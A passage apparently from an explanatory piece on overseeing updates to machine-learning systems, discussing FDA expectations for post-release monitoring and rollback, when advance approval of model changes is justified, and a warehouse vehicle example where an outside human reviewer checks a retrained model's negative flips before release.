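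Other safeguards limit the damage after release. The FDA expects makers to monitor devices in use, and asks how they will respond to risks they didn't foresee and whether they have a plan for rolling back a change. Monitoring can still find errors late. For example, a hospital may take months to discover that a device missed a patient with a rare disease.

A full review of every update would delay repairs and could miss the same faults, but a human reviewer can ask questions that nobody thought of when setting the plan's pass marks. Advance approval is therefore easiest to justify when the changes are narrow, any harm is quickly measurable, and rollback undoes it. Retraining the warehouse vehicle's image model comes close to meeting these conditions if the laser scanner can stop the vehicle regardless of the model's output. Replacing the model with one that also chooses the route does not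 come close, even if the new model scores higher on every existing test.

A plan can also keep a small amount of human judgement in each update. The modification protocol could require someone outside the training team to review the new version's negative flips before every release and give that person the power to stop the release. The reviewer might notice that most of the flips involved crouching workers, even if no pass mark covered crouching.
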